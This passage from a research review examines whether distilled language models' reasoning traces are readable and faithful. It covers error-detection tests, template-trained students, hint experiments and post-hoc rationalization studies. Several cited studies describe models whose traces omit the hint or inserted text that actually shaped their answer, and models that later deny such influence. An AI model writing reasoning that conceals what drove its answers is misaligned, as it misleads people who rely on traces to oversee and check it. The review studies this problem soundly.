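Traces with high transfer utility also made mistakes easier for weak models to catch, at least in mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to judge whether traces were correct, and scored the judgments with F1, which is close to 1 only if the judge flags most of the wrong traces and few of the right ones. With planted errors, the judges scored 0.90 on R1's traces and 0.83 on gpt-oss-120B's. With errors R1 and gpt-oss-120B had made themselves, the scores were 0.85 and 0.47. The second comparison is less fair, because one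 model's errors may be harder to catch than the other's. On the science questions, transfer utility didn't predict how well the judges did once the researchers controlled for length, probably because a small model can't check facts it doesn't know.

Transfer utility isn't a reliable guide to training value either. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, traces from R1 and Magistral-Small taught a 7B student almost equally well, although the two models rank third and last in transfer utility. Students in *Compress-Distill* also learned at least as much from gpt-oss-120B's traces as from much longer ones. A weak model continuing a trace needs the missing steps for that problem, but a student trained on thousands of traces may learn how to solve new problems even from traces too terse to help it with any single problem.

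### What to ask of readers

A good readability test would give people a task that they can fail. For CoTemp QA, researchers could show readers the facts, an answer and a trace, and ask whether the answer is right and, if not, where the reasoning first goes wrong. About half of the traces should contain a planted error. In the Stine Bosse trace, for example, researchers could change Alka's end date from 2011 to 2003, so that the trace wrongly rules out Alka and answers only "Tryg". Each reader should see only one version of each question, so that nobody can find the error by comparing versions.

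The score has to account for false alarms as well as errors found. A simple formula is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A reader who catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct traces scores 70 points, while one who flags everything scores zero. Another group of readers should see only the facts and the answer, because people in the LSAT experiment did just as well without a summary as with one.

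Researchers should also record how long each judgement takes. Readers might find more errors in a raw trace because it shows every date check, but take five times as long. That would be acceptable to someone checking a single medical answer, but not to someone checking thousands of routine ones. The readers should resemble the people who will use the traces, so clinicians should judge medical traces.

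Such a test would need at least 60 readers for each form, compared with 25 in the rating study. This assumes that each reader answers five questions, with errors in half of them, and that researchers need about 150 judgements of faulty traces per form to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 75%. The same readers could also rate how easy each trace was to follow. If their ratings predicted how many errors they caught, later studies could use ratings alone, which are much easier to collect.

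## Whether a readable trace shows how the student reached its answer

A reader can catch every error in a trace and still not know whether the student used the trace to reach its answer. The student might reach an answer first and then write steps that fit it, or write steps that don't affect the answer. This is easiest to check with template traces, because a program can check both of their steps: the question type and the facts that answer the question.

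### Step accuracy in template-trained students

Bhambri and colleagues measured how often students trained on correct templates got each step right and how often they got the answer right. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset and student | Answers, answer-only training | Answers, template training | Question type | Relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 60.0 | 81.2 |
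| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 47.1 | 79.0 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 79.4 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 60.4 | 40.6 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 59.9 | 21.4 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 61.7 | 24.7 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 61.7 | 24.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B named the right facts about as often as it gave the right answer, as we would expect if it copied its answers from those facts. But the two averages could match even if the questions where it named the right facts were not the ones it answered correctly. The smaller students named the right facts for about 79% of the CoTemp QA questions but answered far fewer correctly. Some of their wrong answers were partly right, since Qwen3-1.7B scored 70.6% on F1, which gives credit for overlap with the correct answer.

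On MARCO and bAbI, identifying the question type was the easier step. Training on templates beat answer-only training by a large margin on MARCO, but by only 0.3 points for Llama-3.2-1B. On bAbI, the students answered 94% of the questions correctly but named the right facts for only a quarter of them. A bAbI question needs three facts on average, so the trace has more chances to go wrong. Answer-only students scored even higher on bAbI, so a student evidently doesn't need a trace to answer these questions.

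The template results for the two bAbI students are identical, which may be a copying error. Other percentages in the paper imply that Qwen3-1.7B got about 96.5% of its answers right.

### Where the 28% comes from

Bhambri and colleagues write on the study's project page that correct traces led to correct answers "only 28% of the time". The detailed results don't support the apparent implication that 72% of correct traces preceded a wrong answer.

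The May 2025 version of the paper is also unclear about how often correct traces, meaning those with both steps right, are followed by wrong answers. For Llama-3.2-1B on MARCO, it gives their share as 94.76% of test samples. If that meant all samples, the student could have answered at most about 5% of the questions correctly, but the table gives 33.7%. The figure is consistent with a share of the correct traces, 181 out of 191. If we read the other percentages the same way, we can work out the counts behind them.

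| Dataset and student | Correct traces | Right answers after a correct trace (%) | Right answers after a faulty trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 456 of 950 | 57 | 50 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 361 of 950 | 48 | 41 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 363 of 1,000 | 7 | 37 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 191 of 1,000 | 5 | 40 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 89 of 376 | 96 | 97 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 90 of 376 | 94 | 94 |

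The 28% is probably the share of all questions on which the student got both the trace and the answer right, since none of these rates is 28%. The closest match is Qwen3-1.7B's share on CoTemp QA, which is 261 of 950, or 27.5%. That share is low partly because fewer than half of the student's traces were fully correct.

Even so, a correct trace is only weak evidence of a correct answer. On CoTemp QA, both students were right only about 7 percentage points more often after a correct trace than after a faulty one. A chi-square test, which checks whether the difference could easily be chance, gives 4.5 for Qwen and 4.2 for Llama, just above the usual threshold of 3.84. The paper's own chi-square test found no link between correct traces and correct answers, but it covers only students trained on deliberately wrong traces.

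On MARCO, the student gave the right answer much less often after a correct trace. This may be because questions asking for a description have long answers, which are hard to match even when the student has found the right passage.

### What a mismatch can show

The facts in a template trace normally include the answer. A student that relied on its trace should therefore usually answer correctly when those facts are correct and incorrectly when they aren't. If the accuracy of the answers is only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the facts, that suggests the student gets its answers in some other way.

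A correct answer after a faulty trace doesn't prove that the student ignored the trace. In one example from the paper, the question is where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. Qwen3-1.7B labelled the relation "equal" instead of "during", but then copied out the right fact, about the History Museum of Armenia. The trace counts as faulty because of the wrong label, but a student could still read the right answer from it.

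Such cases may be common. Qwen3-1.7B named the right facts for roughly 750 of the CoTemp QA questions and wrote 456 fully correct traces, so nearly 300 traces had the right facts but the wrong question type. The model gave 249 right answers after faulty traces, and all of them could have come from those nearly 300.

A wrong answer after a trace that names the right facts is harder to explain if the student relies on its trace, though the student could have slipped at the last step. Even perfect agreement between traces and answers wouldn't prove that the student relies on its traces, since it could choose an answer first and then write a trace to match. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that, for reasoning traces in general, observation alone can't distinguish a trace that produces an answer from one that merely fits it.

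Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found a similar mismatch with stricter checks. The team, which includes Kambhampati, trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems with traces written by a program. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always went together. The hardest problems needed 23 operations, compared with at most 15 in training. The model answered 58.0% of them correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers followed an invalid trace.

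More than half of those invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. Someone who had learned to trust the traces on familiar problems could easily miss the change. Some of the errors may be harmless, because the checker rejects a wrong quantity even when it has the same value as the right one. Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness, since a model can do useful reasoning internally while writing an invalid trace.

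### Changing the trace to see whether the answer follows

A better test is to edit the trace. Suppose a template-trained student has named the Tryg and Alka facts for Stine Bosse in its trace. A researcher could replace them with the fact about Nykredit and let the student continue. If it answers "Nykredit", it is taking its answer from the trace. If it still answers "Tryg and Alka", it doesn't depend on the facts it wrote. Changing only the question type in the trace, from "during" to "equal", would test whether that step affects the answer, and deleting the trace would show what the student can do without one. Bhambri and colleagues report no such tests.

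*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that, for students DeepSeek distilled from R1, cutting off the end of a trace changed the answer less than inserting a wrong final value, which models often copied. These students therefore use a conclusion when the trace contains one, but can often reach the same answer without it.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that models gave before and after writing a trace. On multiple-choice questions in common sense, science and law-school reasoning, three R1 students changed their answer 65% of the time. The rate was 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers also fed each trace back one step at a time and measured the probability of the final answer. This probability rose clearly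 in the R1 students, often with a jump near the end.

These traces seem to affect the answer, perhaps because the students were trained to always write a trace first and have low confidence without one. But a trace can affect an answer and still omit the reason for it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to the questions, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", with X chosen at random. When a hint changed the answer, they checked the trace for an acknowledgment that the student had used it.

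In the two smaller R1 students, traces that didn't acknowledge the hint often still moved the student towards the hinted answer. A reader of such a trace would see steps that influenced the student, but not the hint that had shaped those steps. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore treat influence and faithfulness as separate properties.

Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards may not reveal the reason either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting text into models' traces changed their answers. When asked to explain the change, the models failed to acknowledge the inserted text in over 90% of cases with extreme hints.

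### Training on text written with the answer known

GPT-4o-mini could see R1's answer when it wrote the post-hoc explanations and summaries, but a student trained on them has no answer to work from. The student may learn to choose an answer early and use the trace to justify it.

The summaries may be more likely than the explanations to leave out how the student reached its answer. A student trained to write summaries like the one for Stine Bosse has to name Tryg and Alka before it has written any comparison, so most of the work doesn't appear in the trace. The same is true of templates, but the explanation goes through the eliminations first.

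Teachers tend to justify an answer they can see. In *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), researchers replaced the correct answer in a teacher's instructions with a wrong one and counted how often the teacher's reasoning ended at that wrong answer. On 84 science and biology questions, the teacher did so four to five times as often as one that saw no answer. The paper argues that students inherit the habit, but this test covers only teachers.

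Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a visible answer steers each token of a trace:

A = (1/|R|) Σₜ [H(next token | Q, R₍<ₜ₎) − H(next token | Q, A*, R₍<ₜ₎)]

Q is the question, A* is the answer, |R| is the trace's length in tokens and R₍<ₜ₎ is the trace before token t. H is entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability across many possible next tokens. If two tokens are equally likely without the answer and only one is possible with it, the difference in entropy at that position is 1 bit. The score A is high when giving the model the answer greatly reduces entropy throughout the trace.

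Telling the writer to hide the answer made the problem slightly worse, raising the score from 47.5 to 52.5 on the researchers' rescaled version of this measure. The score fell to 33.3 when the writer first outlined the steps without specific results (for example, "calculate the ratio") and then filled them in. Students trained on the outlined traces were also more accurate than those trained on traces written with the answer visible. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether the students' own traces were faithful.

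In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of what students learn, training models to predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases. Their teacher model saw both the case and the judgment. With a free prompt, it tended to explain backwards from the judgment. A stricter prompt required it to go from the facts to the law, then to the charge and the sentence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each kind of explanation, then applied the same reinforcement learning.

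Legal experts then changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the amount of a drug, and checked whether the model's output changed as the law requires. It did in 60% of cases after training on the answer-first explanations and in 83% after training on the others. This supports the worry about justification and suggests that the order of the steps matters even when the writer knows the answer. But the experts edited the cases, not the traces, so a model could pass by responding to the new fact without relying on its trace. The models were also tested after reinforcement learning, which may have widened or narrowed the gap.

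One of the sample outputs in *JPO* shows that a well-ordered trace can still rely on an unsupported claim. In the case, a man pushes a neighbour, who breaks a leg. The trace moves from the facts to the charge, then justifies a shorter sentence by saying that the man surrendered voluntarily. The case facts printed above it don't mention a surrender.

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that distillation can add false statements to a student's traces even as its answers improve. They trained Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, but the share of steps that an AI judge marked as factually wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. Two clinical experts checked 450 steps without knowing which model had written them and also found an increase, of about 13 percentage points.

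For 4.3% of the training traces, the teacher had seen the correct option and reasoned towards it. When Jiang and colleagues removed those traces and retrained the student, the average increase in errors per question fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a set of 500 questions. This small group of traces seems to have caused a disproportionate share of the increase, though most of it had other causes. These errors are factual, and the student can still have reached its answer through a false step.

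Some studies use "faithfulness" in a weaker sense. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) scores a student as faithful when an AI judge finds that its trace supports its answer. A student that had learned only to justify its answers would score very well on this measure.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same student on raw traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations, then edited the student's traces to see which kind it relied on. It is therefore unknown whether training on summaries or explanations makes a student's traces less faithful than training on raw traces does.

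A developer could also train a student to depend on its trace. In *SCOTT* (2023), a teacher received a wrong answer and wrote an argument for it. The student then learned to give that wrong answer whenever it had the argument in front of it, using the loss

L = −Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | q, r′, a₍<ᵢ₎)

where q is the question, r′ the misleading argument and aᵢ the i-th token of the wrong answer. The aim is to stop the student from going straight from the question to a familiar answer. Such a student would be more likely to follow its trace, but it could still write a trace that argues for the professor's answer without mentioning the professor.
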